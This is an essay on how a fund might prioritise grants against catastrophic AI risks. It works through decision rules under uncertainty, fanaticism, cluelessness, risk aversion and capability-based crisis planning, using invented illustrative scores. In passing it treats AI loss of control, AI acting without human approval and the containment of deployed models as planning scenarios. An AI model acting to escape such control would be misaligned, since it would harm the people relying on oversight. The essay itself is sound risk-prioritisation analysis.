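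But delay could also make some risks worse. If only careful developers slow down, a less careful company or government may catch up and build the first very powerful system. This is why Amodei would pair any slowdown with limits on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a two-year delay might lead to many deaths. Other dangers, such as nuclear war, would continue in the meantime.

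A slowdown could help someone stage a coup. To enforce a limit on training, officials would need to know who was training large models and have the power to stop them. They might also license only a few companies. These measures could concentrate control of advanced AI, which would make a coup easier.

Suppose, as a separate guess, that an international slowdown would lower the chance of loss of control from 10% to 8% and of a biological attack from 4% to 3.8%, but raise the chance of a coup from 3% to 4%. The total risk would fall by 1.2 percentage points. If the chance of loss of control fell by only half a point, the total would rise by 0.3 points. Two people could agree on how much the slowdown would raise the chance of a coup and still disagree about whether it was worthwhile, because one expected the extra safety research to do more to prevent loss of control.

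### Objections to slowing down

Some people reject a slowdown because they think it can't happen. Companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each may prefer that everybody slows down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Governments face a similar problem. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. This competition is a strong argument against a company slowing alone, but a weaker one against the letter, whose signers want tools that would bind rivals too. The American and Chinese governments have also agreed on at least a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, although this is far less than an agreement to limit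 the pace of development.

Another objection is that the slowdown would be harmful even if it worked. Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* (2026) summarises one version, in which pausing research makes AI more dangerous because defending against misuse requires hands-on experience. Amodei's case for pacing relies on studying current models, so he could accept much of this argument. The objection is stronger against a ban on all research than against a limit on how quickly companies build stronger models.

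Other critics consider the proposals much too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superhuman AI, thinks that "security measures" and "oversight" will be futile once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. He thinks the extra time is useful only if people use it to avoid building such systems. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry to raise its standards, because leading also pushes competitors to go faster. Amodei admits this tension. He argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without the company.

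The fund can pay for verification tools without settling these disputes first. If governments later want a slowdown, they will need a way to check compliance, and developing one may take years. If no agreement follows, the tools may still help evaluators who inspect individual companies, but the fund should count only that smaller benefit in those cases.

### How work on shared causes fails

The most common failure is probably a long causal chain with one weak link. For the verification project to weaken the race, engineers have to find a method that works, companies have to let inspectors use it, rivals have to trust the results, governments have to permit an agreement, and the companies have to slow down because of it. If the steps are equally likely to succeed, each needs about an 87% chance for the whole chain to reach 50%. If four have a 90% chance and one has a 10% chance, the whole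 chain has a 6.6% chance, and the project is worth 0.03 points instead of 0.225. Making the four strong steps certain would raise the project's value by only half, while raising the weak one to 20% would double it. If a proposal describes the engineering at length but barely mentions the agreement, the agreement is probably the weak link.

A project can also improve a measure of a risk without reducing the risk itself. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. A fund that measured the race by counting public releases might then appear to succeed while companies built and used stronger systems internally. Withholding those systems might lower the risk of biological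 attacks, since attackers couldn't use them, but leave the risk of loss of control unchanged. The warning sign is that one measure improves while others closer to the harm stay the same. Evaluators inside the companies could check for this by comparing the release count with how fast the internal models were improving.

Some measures lower one risk and raise another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that travel restrictions in a pandemic may make it harder for terrorists to move around but also slow the search for a treatment. People sometimes object to nuclear winter shelters because leaders who felt safer might be more willing to go to war. Ord thinks such reactions usually cancel only part of the benefit. Still, funders should be suspicious of an estimate in which every effect is good. Someone who works on preventing coups should review plans for a slowdown, and someone who works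 on loss of control should review plans to prevent coups.

Finally, a goal can be so broad that nothing would count as failing to reach it. Soares objects that "address emerging risks" in the July letter could refer to today's security problems or to the end of humanity. The ambiguity probably helped the letter attract signatures, and thezvi defends it for that reason, but it would be a flaw in a grant. Kasirzadeh argues for standards tied to specific, observable failures, though a fund that followed this too strictly would neglect dangers that nobody can yet measure. A fund can usually set a goal between these extremes. For example, it could replace "improve international coordination" with a goal it could fail to reach, such as "two competing companies let the same inspectors check their training runs by the end of 2027."

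## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Almost every comparison the fund has made so far multiplies the result of a grant by a probability that its staff guessed. The staff may agree on what a plan would achieve if AI research became fully automated before 2029, but not know whether the chance of that is 25% or 60%. Some decision rules let them choose without settling on a probability, but these rules have problems too.

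### Three rules applied to one table

Suppose the staff draw up three plans. The early plan spends all the money on work that helps if full automation comes before 2029. The late plan spends it all on work that helps if full automation comes later, and the mixed plan divides the money between the two. The plans' scores are invented, and one unit is a hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed.

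| Plan | Score if AI comes early | Score if AI comes late | Worst score | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Late | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The mixed plan scores a little more than 5.5, the average of the other two, because both kinds of work have diminishing returns.

If $p$ is the chance that AI comes early, the early plan has an expected value of $10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p$. The late plan has an expected value of $9 - 8p$, and the mixed plan is always worth 6. So the early plan is best when $p$ is above 50%, the late plan is best when $p$ is below 37.5%, and the mixed plan is best in between. At the staff's original estimate of 25%, the late plan is best. If they raised their estimate to 50% after the November forecasts, the early and mixed plans would tie.

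*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out two rules that need no probabilities. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, selects the plan whose worst score is highest. That is the mixed plan, whose worst score is 6.

Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan for the scenario that occurs. If $w(c,s)$ is the score of plan $c$ in scenario $s$, the rule picks the plan with the smallest value of

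$$\max_s \left[\max_d w(d,s) - w(c,s)\right],$$

where $d$ ranges over all the available plans. The early plan is perfect if AI comes early, but if AI comes late it scores 2 when the fund could have had 9, a regret of 7. The mixed plan is never more than 4 units short, so this rule picks it too.

Choosing the mixed plan for safety can reduce what the fund expects to achieve. If the chance of early arrival is 60%, the early plan is worth 6.8 units and the mixed plan gives up 0.8 of them, about an eighth. At 90%, it gives up 3.2 units. The mixed plan therefore protects against misjudging the timing at a small loss when the staff's probability is near the middle, but at a large loss when the evidence clearly points one way.

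### The defects of each rule

An expected value is only as good as the probabilities behind it. Suppose the staff choose the early plan using a probability of 60%, when better evidence would have given 30%. At 30%, the early plan is worth 4.4 units and the late plan 6.6, so they end up 2.2 units worse off than if they had chosen the late plan. With the mixed plan, they would have been only 0.6 units worse off.

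Maximin has the opposite fault, because it ignores everything except the worst case. It would choose a plan whose worst score was 6 over one that scored 5.9 if AI came early and 50 if it came late. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, describes maximin's choices as often too conservative for this sort of reason. Maximin also gives no way to choose between plans with the same worst score. Every plan would have a worst score of 0 if the staff added a scenario in which AI escapes control next month and no plan helps.

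Minimax regret depends on which plans are on the list, including plans that nobody will choose. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that scores 14 if AI comes early and 0 if it comes late. The largest regrets are now 7 for the early plan, 8 for the mixed plan, 9 for the crash programme and 13 for the late plan. A fund following the rule would reject the crash programme but switch from the mixed plan to the early one, although neither plan's scores have changed. Defenders of the rule can reply that a new option changes how much the fund would be giving up. Even so, a staff member who favoured the early plan could get it adopted by proposing a more extreme one. The fund can guard against this by repeating the calculation without the plans it has already rejected.

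All three rules also consider only the scenarios that someone thought to list. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* describes decision theory as the study of "known unknowns", and that description applies to the cautious rules as much as to expected value.

The rules can be combined. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain numbers inside each climate model, where there is some basis for probabilities. It then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the different model structures, because there is no strong consensus on which structure is right. This favoured cutting emissions faster, so a cautious rule doesn't always lead to doing less. The fund could similarly use probabilities for how an epidemic spreads, where there are past cases, and regret for the disputed ways in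 which an AI system might escape control.

Often the staff won't need a special rule. They can ask whether the chance of early arrival is above 50%, below 37.5% or in between, which is easier than agreeing on a number. They can also ask how much it would be worth to know when AI will arrive. If the chance of early arrival is 50%, someone who knew the timing in advance could always choose the right plan and expect 9.5 units, compared with 6 for the best plan without that knowledge. No study could give the fund perfect knowledge, but the difference of 3.5 units shows why *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises funders to pay for research that reduces "decision-relevant uncertainty". It also warns against waiting for experts to agree, because they may keep disagreeing until events settle the matter.

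### Robust Decision Making

Anyone can compare three plans across two scenarios by hand. Robust Decision Making extends the comparison to thousands of scenarios. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes how the method uses computers to test plans against many possible futures instead of trying to predict the future better. In the essay *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that analysis based on predictions can undermine trust when experts and officials are both sure to be surprised.

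The fund could go through the steps as follows.

1. **State the aims.** The staff decide that a plan succeeds if it removes at least 5 units of risk.
2. **List the plans.** They start with the early, late and mixed plans.
3. **Run the plans across many futures.** The first table assumed that AI companies would let outside researchers study their newest models. The staff now also consider futures in which the companies refuse.
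4. **Find the conditions under which each plan fails.**
5. **Revise the plans and test them again.**

A real analysis would vary dozens of assumptions. This one has four futures.

| Future | Early plan | Late plan | Mixed plan | Revised mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI early, companies give access | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| AI early, companies refuse | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| AI late, companies give access | 2 | 9 | 6 | 5.5 |
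| AI late, companies refuse | 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The late plan fails whenever AI comes early. The mixed plan fails only when AI comes early and the companies also refuse access, so the staff move some of its money to research on openly available models, which needs nobody's permission. The revised plan is half a unit worse than the mixed plan when the companies cooperate, but it passes in all four futures.

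Thousands of futures are too many to search for failures by reading a table. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, which proposes using the method in AI governance, explains that analysts use a search technique to isolate clusters of futures in which a plan does badly. It gives the board game Othello as an example. A player could test a simple strategy, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, on billions of games, instead of predicting the opponent's most likely moves and preparing for those. If the strategy turned out to work only until the endgame, the player could prepare a different one for the endgame.

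People using this method can easily mistake the share of futures in which a plan fails for the probability that it will fail. The unrevised mixed plan fails in one future out of four, but if there were a 50% chance of early arrival and, independently, an 80% chance that the companies would refuse, it would have a 40% chance of failing. Picking the plan that passes in the most futures means giving each future the same weight, which is a probability judgement that nobody has defended. The search for failures doesn't need this assumption and is probably the more useful part of the method for the fund.

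It is also unclear why the fund should settle for 5 units. A threshold makes sense when something definite happens at that point, such as a dam overflowing, but a plan that removes 4.9 units is barely worse than one that removes 5. The staff should try other thresholds and see whether their choice changes.

### Applications to AI policy

At least one study has applied the full method to AI policy. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of simulated futures. The futures differed in how quickly automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. The packages distinguished "horizontal" automation, which replaces human labour in new tasks, from "vertical" automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out. Sytsma scored the packages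 on income growth, inequality, regret and how often they reached the desired outcome.

All the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whichever aim they served. But the aims were growth and equality, and the model left out catastrophes, so the finding is robust only with respect to those two aims. AI research is itself becoming partly automated, so subsidizing improvements to automated work might speed up the process that people worried about loss of control want to slow.

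*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, applies the same idea using judgement instead of simulation. It considers five scenarios: progress slows; a few companies dominate; the United States and China race; an incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads to international cooperation; and AI systems automate their own improvement. Evaluators rated more than 40 policy options for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance in each scenario, and kept 20. CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious downsides to it in a particular scenario.

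The list of urgent actions included research on AI safety and on protecting models against misuse. It also included a unified European capital market, which would help European companies raise money for advanced AI. The exercise was about Europe's strategic position, and such a market may well serve Europe in every scenario. But a fund trying to weaken the race between developers might regard it as harmful.

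For catastrophic AI risk, there seem to be only proposals. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests building a shared, open model that think tanks could adapt. Its author had seen no computational work of this kind in AI governance, though Sytsma's study is a partial exception. The author acknowledges that if many think tanks used versions of one model, they would all miss whatever it left out, whereas today they make different mistakes. Also, nobody has a well-tested model of how an AI system would escape control, and Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus even on more basic questions. Running a bad model 10,000 times would show how its assumptions interact without making them any more accurate.

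### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Another problem with expected value, which better probabilities wouldn't fix, is that a large enough loss dominates the calculation however improbable it is.

Some philosophers think we should accept this. In *In Defence of Fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson (2022) imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund speculative physics research that has a minuscule chance of allowing a vast number of happy lives in the far future. Fanaticism is the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better. The counterpart for losses is that, for any certain harm, even a tiny chance of a disaster is worse if the disaster is bad enough.

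One argument for fanaticism proceeds in small steps. You would surely prefer a 90% chance of saving ten lives to saving one for certain. You might then prefer an 81% chance of saving a hundred. Each further step reduces the chance by a tenth and multiplies the number of lives by ten. After 200 steps, the chance is below one in a billion. If each gamble is better than the option before it, and a series of improvements always ends in something better than the starting point, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who disagrees has to name the step they would refuse and explain why reducing the chance by a tenth matters so much more there than it did before.

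Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every solution is unattractive. We can be reckless and accept the last gamble. We can be timid, which means at some point turning down a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or we can give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They don't claim to know which is right.

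Wilkinson's other main argument concerns facts that nobody's choice can affect. Some theories avoid fanaticism by counting each extra unit of value for less when the world already contains a lot. A donor who follows such a theory may have to study how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley before deciding where to send her money. She might even know that she would prefer the physics research whatever she found, and still prefer to save the person from malaria until she has looked. But Jeffrey Sanford Russell finds in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024) that the general principle behind this argument is inconsistent with fanaticism. Restricting the principle can rescue the argument but weakens it.

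The most direct alternative is to ignore very small probabilities. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The fund's best grant lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.30 percentage points, or about 1 in 330, which is above both thresholds. But someone who gave 1,000 dollars towards it would lower the risk by only about 1 in 3.3 million. Under Buffon's rule, each of the 10,000 donors who together fund the grant should ignore their own effect. Dividing a risk into narrower ones can also push each of them below the threshold, just as it could change the ranking in the Delphi study.

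A more practical reply is to adjust the estimates. In a 2011 essay for GiveWell, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should move an estimate towards what is typical, and move it further the rougher it is. Suppose that most grants have values near zero, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 3 then falls to $10/(1+3^2) = 1$. An estimate of 100 with a standard error of 100 falls to about 0.01, so the grant that first looked ten times better is now rated a hundred times worse. A correction this severe assumes that extremely good grants are as rare as a normal distribution implies. If a few grants are in fact thousands of times better than the rest, the correction would hide them.

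Estimates of the value of the long future are very rough. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model that Thorstad used by letting the value of each period grow in several ways. If extinction risk stays at 1% per century and every century has the same value, the future is worth 99 times as much as the first century. If value instead grows with the cube of time, a curve that researchers have used for expansion into space, the future is worth about 590 million times as much as the first century. For someone who gives cubic growth a 1% chance and constant value the other 99%, cubic growth contributes about 60,000 times as much to the expected total. A rule for ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't help here, because 1% isn't a tiny probability.

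Under fanaticism, the fund would favour whichever risk has the worst conceivable outcome. In the staff's ten-year guesses, that was the coup, because of the chance of vast and lasting suffering. But a consistent fanatic has no reason to stop at AI, since some strange physics project may have an even larger possible benefit. At the probabilities in this example, people who reject fanaticism can still justify funding work on catastrophic risk by the lives of the 8 billion people alive today. They lose only the argument that the long future makes this work overwhelmingly more important than everything else.

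### Unforeseeable effects and cluelessness

The fund's tables include only the effects its staff thought of. Helping a stranger across the road may delay a driver, change when a couple conceives a child, and so alter who exists for the rest of history. These effects could be far larger than the one the helper intended, and nobody can predict them.

Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, thinks this case is less troubling than it looks. For every disaster that might follow from stopping, an equally likely one might follow from walking on, so the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. She calls this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness, which is worse, arises when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no good way to weigh them. For example, distributing malaria nets saves children, but it also changes the size of the population, which may have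 good and bad effects for centuries.

The fund's training grant is a clear example. New safety researchers may find ways to prevent a takeover, but some of them may take jobs that make AI more capable. Safer products may also attract more investment and speed up AI development. These effects are all systematic, and the staff could argue for years about the grant's net effect.

Staff who can't honestly give a single probability may prefer to give a range. Suppose they can say only that the chance of early arrival is between 30% and 60%. As the probability rises across that range, the value of the early plan rises from 4.4 to 6.8, the value of the late plan falls from 6.6 to 4.2, and the value of the mixed plan stays at 6. The late plan is therefore best at 30% and the early plan at 60%. If a plan counts as better only when it is better at every probability in the range, the staff can't rank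 any of the three. Other ranges would still let them choose. The early plan is best at every probability from 55% to 70%, and the mixed plan is best at every probability from 40% to 48%.

Long-run side effects greatly widen the range. If each plan might also do unforeseen good or harm worth anything from −5 to +5 units on average, and these effects are unrelated across plans, then even at exactly 60% the early plan is worth between 1.8 and 11.8 units and the mixed plan between 1 and 11. The 0.8-unit difference is no longer enough to favour the early plan. Andreas Mogensen (2021), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that on this approach an impartial donor may have no reason to prefer preventing malaria deaths to granting the wishes of sick children in rich countries.

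The staff could insist on a best guess, but any single number would probably be made up. They do have to act, and whatever they do will treat one plan as at least as good as the others. But if they thought two plans equally good, adding a tenth of a unit to either should settle the choice. People who feel clueless usually find that it doesn't, which suggests that they don't regard the plans as equal.

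Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), reply that some effects on the far future are easier to foresee than others. Extinction is permanent, so someone who prevents it doesn't have to trace a thousand years of consequences to know that the effect lasts. This is a good reason to prefer preventing permanent catastrophes to, say, speeding up economic growth. But it doesn't show which grants prevent them, and the doubts about the training grant mostly concern the next ten years.

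In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Mogensen suggest judging the procedures people use to make decisions instead of ranking every act by its total consequences. In ordinary life, a procedure that ignores the distant future may work better than one that accounts for it incorrectly. That is reassuring for someone choosing between local charities, but a fund whose purpose is to change the distant future can't ignore it so easily.

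In a 2025 series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that people's intuitive best guesses deserve little trust because they haven't even conceived of many of the outcomes that matter, which is a deeper problem than vague probabilities. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and colleagues (2025), proposes setting aside the consequences about which we are clueless and acting on the rest. A donor could then prefer malaria nets because of the children they save, without any view about population in 2500. But the answer may depend on how one groups the consequences. The training grant may look good if the fund sets aside everything after 2040, but little of the grant's effect is left if the fund sets aside every effect that depends on AI companies' decisions.

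Cluelessness counts most heavily against work on distant risks, because a longer chain of events has more places where an effect can switch between good and bad. It gives less reason to avoid working on a large risk that is close. The fund can favor work that has its main effect soon and has few ways of doing harm, such as audits for secret loyalties. General-purpose help, such as training more people or raising more money, is less safe than it looks, because its value depends entirely on what somebody later does with it.

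### The wish to make a difference

Many donors are also bothered by how unlikely the fund's grants are to save anyone. Suppose a grant of $10 million lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. It saves 8 million people in expectation, but there is a 99.9% chance that it saves no one. If saving a life from malaria costs $5,000, the same money would almost certainly save about 2,000 people.

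A donor who is averse enough to failure would prefer the malaria grant. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) lets people give less weight to improbable gains. In one common version, they square the probability. The extinction grant then counts as $0.001^2 \times 8$ billion, or 8,000 lives, and still ranks above the malaria grant. If the donor cubes the probability, the extinction grant counts as only 8 lives and ranks far below it.

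Those calculations apply the weights to the difference that the donor makes. The same attitude has the opposite effect when applied to how the world turns out. If humanity has an 84% chance of survival, squaring that probability gives a value of 0.7056. Raising the chance to 84.1% raises the value by 0.00168, which is 1.68 times the gain in expected value. Someone who fears bad outcomes for the world should usually care more about preventing extinction, while someone who fears having achieved nothing should care less.

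Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Thomas criticise the second attitude in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024). They think true benevolence is a wish for the world to be better, which can conflict with a wish to be the one who makes it better. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the world has a value of 10 (heads) or 0 (tails). One grant adds 1 in either case, so the world ends up at 11 or 1. Another grant changes the 10 to 1.5 and the 0 to 11.5. The second grant is plainly better for the world, because an even chance of 11.5 or 1.5 is better than an even chance of 11 or 1. But the donor would lower the value by 8.5 if the coin lands heads and raise it by 11.5 if it lands tails. Someone who wants to be sure of making a positive difference will therefore choose the first grant, which leaves the world with worse prospects.

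When many people share this same preference for being sure of achieving something, acting on it can produce a result that they would all consider worse. Imagine 10,000 donors, each of whom can save one person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option, they save 10,000 people. If they all gamble on independent projects, they save about 20,000 on average and almost certainly more than 14,000.

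That argument is weaker for extinction, because survival is a single event. If 100 grants each lower the same risk by 0.1 percentage points, together they lower it by 10 points, which still leaves about a 90% chance that they change nothing. Pooling the grants makes success much more likely, but not nearly certain, as it does for the 10,000 donors. A donor who can't accept those odds will have to leave the prevention of extinction to others.

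Researchers at Rethink Priorities have studied what these attitudes mean for real choices in a series on alternatives to maximising expected value, which includes Muñoz Morán's model. In another part of the series, *How Can Risk Aversion Affect Your Cause Prioritization?* (2023), Laura Duffy compared causes under several kinds of risk aversion. Campaigns to free hens from cages did well under nearly all of them, given the project's estimates of how much hens can suffer. The case for spending on existential risk depended much more on the kind and strength of a donor's risk aversion.

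The wish to make a difference favours present harms over distant risks, and a smaller risk that a grant could largely remove over a larger one that it would barely reduce. It may also explain some choices that people justify in other ways. A foundation that funds only projects with measurable results may say that it wants good evidence, when it also wants to avoid spending its money for nothing. Its staff can test this by asking whether they would still prefer the measurable project if another foundation were paying. If they would then prefer the riskier project, they think it is worth funding but don't want to risk their own foundation's money on it.

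## Dividing the effort and revising the choice

The people whom a coup or an epidemic would harm benefit if the world as a whole puts enough effort into each danger. A donor with 10 million dollars supplies only a small part of that effort, and those people gain nothing from the donor's own grants being balanced. A donor who hates the thought of achieving nothing might still split the money between several risks, so that at least one grant is likely to work. Investors spread their money for a similar reason, since they have to live on whatever is left.

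### When to spread and when to concentrate

Diminishing returns favour splitting a budget across risks once it is large enough to use up the best opportunities. The fund's 10 million dollars would raise total spending on coups from 10 to 20 million, and even then the next dollar would do more good there than anywhere else. With equal tractability and logarithmic returns, a fund with 50 million dollars should put about 33 million into coups, 17 million into biosecurity and still nothing into loss of control.

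Disagreement over values can justify splitting even a small budget. Suppose half of the staff mainly want to prevent deaths in the next ten years and would spend all 10 million dollars on biosecurity, while the other half want to prevent permanent losses and would spend it all on work on coups. If they toss a coin for the whole budget, each side can expect, on average, 50% of what 10 million dollars would achieve in its area. Both sides do better if they divide the money evenly, because 5 million dollars achieves 53% of what 10 million would in biosecurity and 58% on coups.

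Skills are harder to divide than money. A virologist who splits her time equally among three risks may never learn enough about audits or military procurement to be useful. Many projects also have a minimum useful scale. If a team needs five people for two years before it produces anything, five funders who each pay for one person on a different team may get no results.

Having other funders in the field is a further reason to concentrate. Ten funders who each know one subject well can cover a field better than ten who each know a little about everything, as long as they tell one another what they plan to do.

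### How three organisations choose

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, explains in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, it adds that neglectedness alone isn't enough. For uncertain projects, it looks for a credible plan, people with the right expertise and the possibility of partial progress.

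Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the funder has tried to equalise marginal returns across its causes. The funder now wants to give this less attention, because many of its best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or helped build an organisation. The letter calls the funder's approach to AI "diversified", with no single theory of how to make AI go well.

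Later in the year, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gave these totals:

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In March it warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. It now says powerful AI may come sooner than it expected, and that new donors may soon arrive with more money than existing organisations can use. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. One of its teams plans specifically for powerful AI within the next few years, while the others hedge by planning for a range of dates.

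Coefficient Giving explains why it is spending more, but not how it decided to divide the money. The AI work in the table received five to six times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025, and neither document gives estimates of marginal returns that would let an outsider check this ratio.

The UK government's AI Security Institute publishes its criteria but discloses even less about its budget. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists three criteria: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government research body is best placed to supply the solution. The institute's six areas are cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute says its work is too sensitive to publish in full, and the agenda gives no details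 on dual-use science, the area closest to the fund's biological risk.

None of the six areas is about a seizure of power by a small group. Some unpublished work may cover it, but the list slightly supports the fund's guess that few others are working on coups.

The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives a budget of 66 million pounds a year but doesn't break it down by risk. According to its *Grants* page, the institute also offers outside projects 50,000 to 200,000 pounds each through its Challenge Fund, and asks applicants for research that would not happen without the money. This applies the idea of neglectedness to a single project. The Alignment Project, a separate international fund that the institute supports, awarded over 27 million pounds to more than 60 projects in its first round.

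The third organisation, EA Funds, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund made more than 820 grants worth just under 35 million dollars, an average of about 43,000 dollars each. The new fund starts with about 1 million dollars and expects most grants to be below 150,000 dollars, because larger funders already serve established organisations and often can't process small applications. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to do enough good to justify the rest. It won't support biosecurity work unless AI is involved, because it sees fewer opportunities there and has little expertise in the field.

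This is a case of one funder specializing so that the field as a whole can spread its effort. EA Funds also plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why, including totals by cause, which would help other funders see what it doesn't fund.

### Planning by capabilities

A government can't specialise in this way, because it has to respond to whatever happens. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose that governments ask what they would need to be able to do in many possible crises, instead of preparing for the crises they think most likely. Influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's pandemic plans did not account for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

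The first step is to assemble a broad set of scenarios. The August paper covers loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each class of risk, it uses three yes-or-no questions and seeks a scenario for each of the eight possible combinations of answers. For concentration of power, the questions are whether anyone intends the outcome, whether they have the authority to use AI in this way, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Choosing scenarios without such a scheme can distort the plan. For example, American officials once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

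The next step is to list capabilities, each combining an action with its object, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario, raters judge whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

A government can then apply whichever rule suits its aims. Under a no-regret rule, it would choose capabilities that help in the most scenarios without severe side effects. Under an insurance rule, it would choose those that help in the worst scenarios and have no substitute, because cheap protection against a very bad outcome can be worth buying even if it is useless in every other case.

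In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But when only decisive capabilities counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models in 32%. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber attacks.

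Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative, and there are good reasons to. "Mobilise institutions" is broad enough to fit almost any crisis, which favours it in the ranking, just as a broad category favours a risk in a survey. Counting scenarios also gives each one equal weight, an assumption that can be hidden in Robust Decision Making too. The method produces an order of preparation, but not a budget or a date for spending it.

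In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If that holds up, a government with 11 of them may be hardly better off than one with none, and most of the benefit would come only when it adds the last one. The fund should therefore find out which capabilities a government already has before paying for another. Two of the paper's suggestions are cheap enough to start with: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist.

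### What a study is worth

Before committing the 10 million dollars to preventing coups, the staff could pay for a study of whether audits can find well-hidden loyalties. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that audits work and the grant removes 0.50 percentage points of risk, and a 40% chance that audits fail and the grant removes nothing. The average is 0.30 points, which is the estimate they have been using. Their next choice, biosecurity, removes 0.13 points.

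After a perfect study, the money would go to work on preventing coups 60% of the time and to biosecurity the other 40%. The expected reduction would be 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.13, or about 0.35 points. Perfect information would therefore add about 0.05 points, before subtracting the cost of the study.

Real studies make mistakes. The next table assumes that a study is equally reliable whether or not audits work.

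| Reliability of the study | Chance that it reports failure | Value of the coup grant after such a report | Best grant after such a report | Expected reduction with the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 0.14 | Coups | 0.30 |
| 90% | 42% | 0.07 | Biosecurity | 0.32 |
| 100% | 40% | 0 | Biosecurity | 0.35 |

The 80% study is worth nothing. The staff would learn a good deal about audits from it, but they would still fund work on coups even after a bad result. The 90% study could change their decision. If it cost $500,000 out of the same budget, the expected reduction would be about 0.31 points, slightly better than with no study. At just under $1 million, the cost would cancel the benefit.

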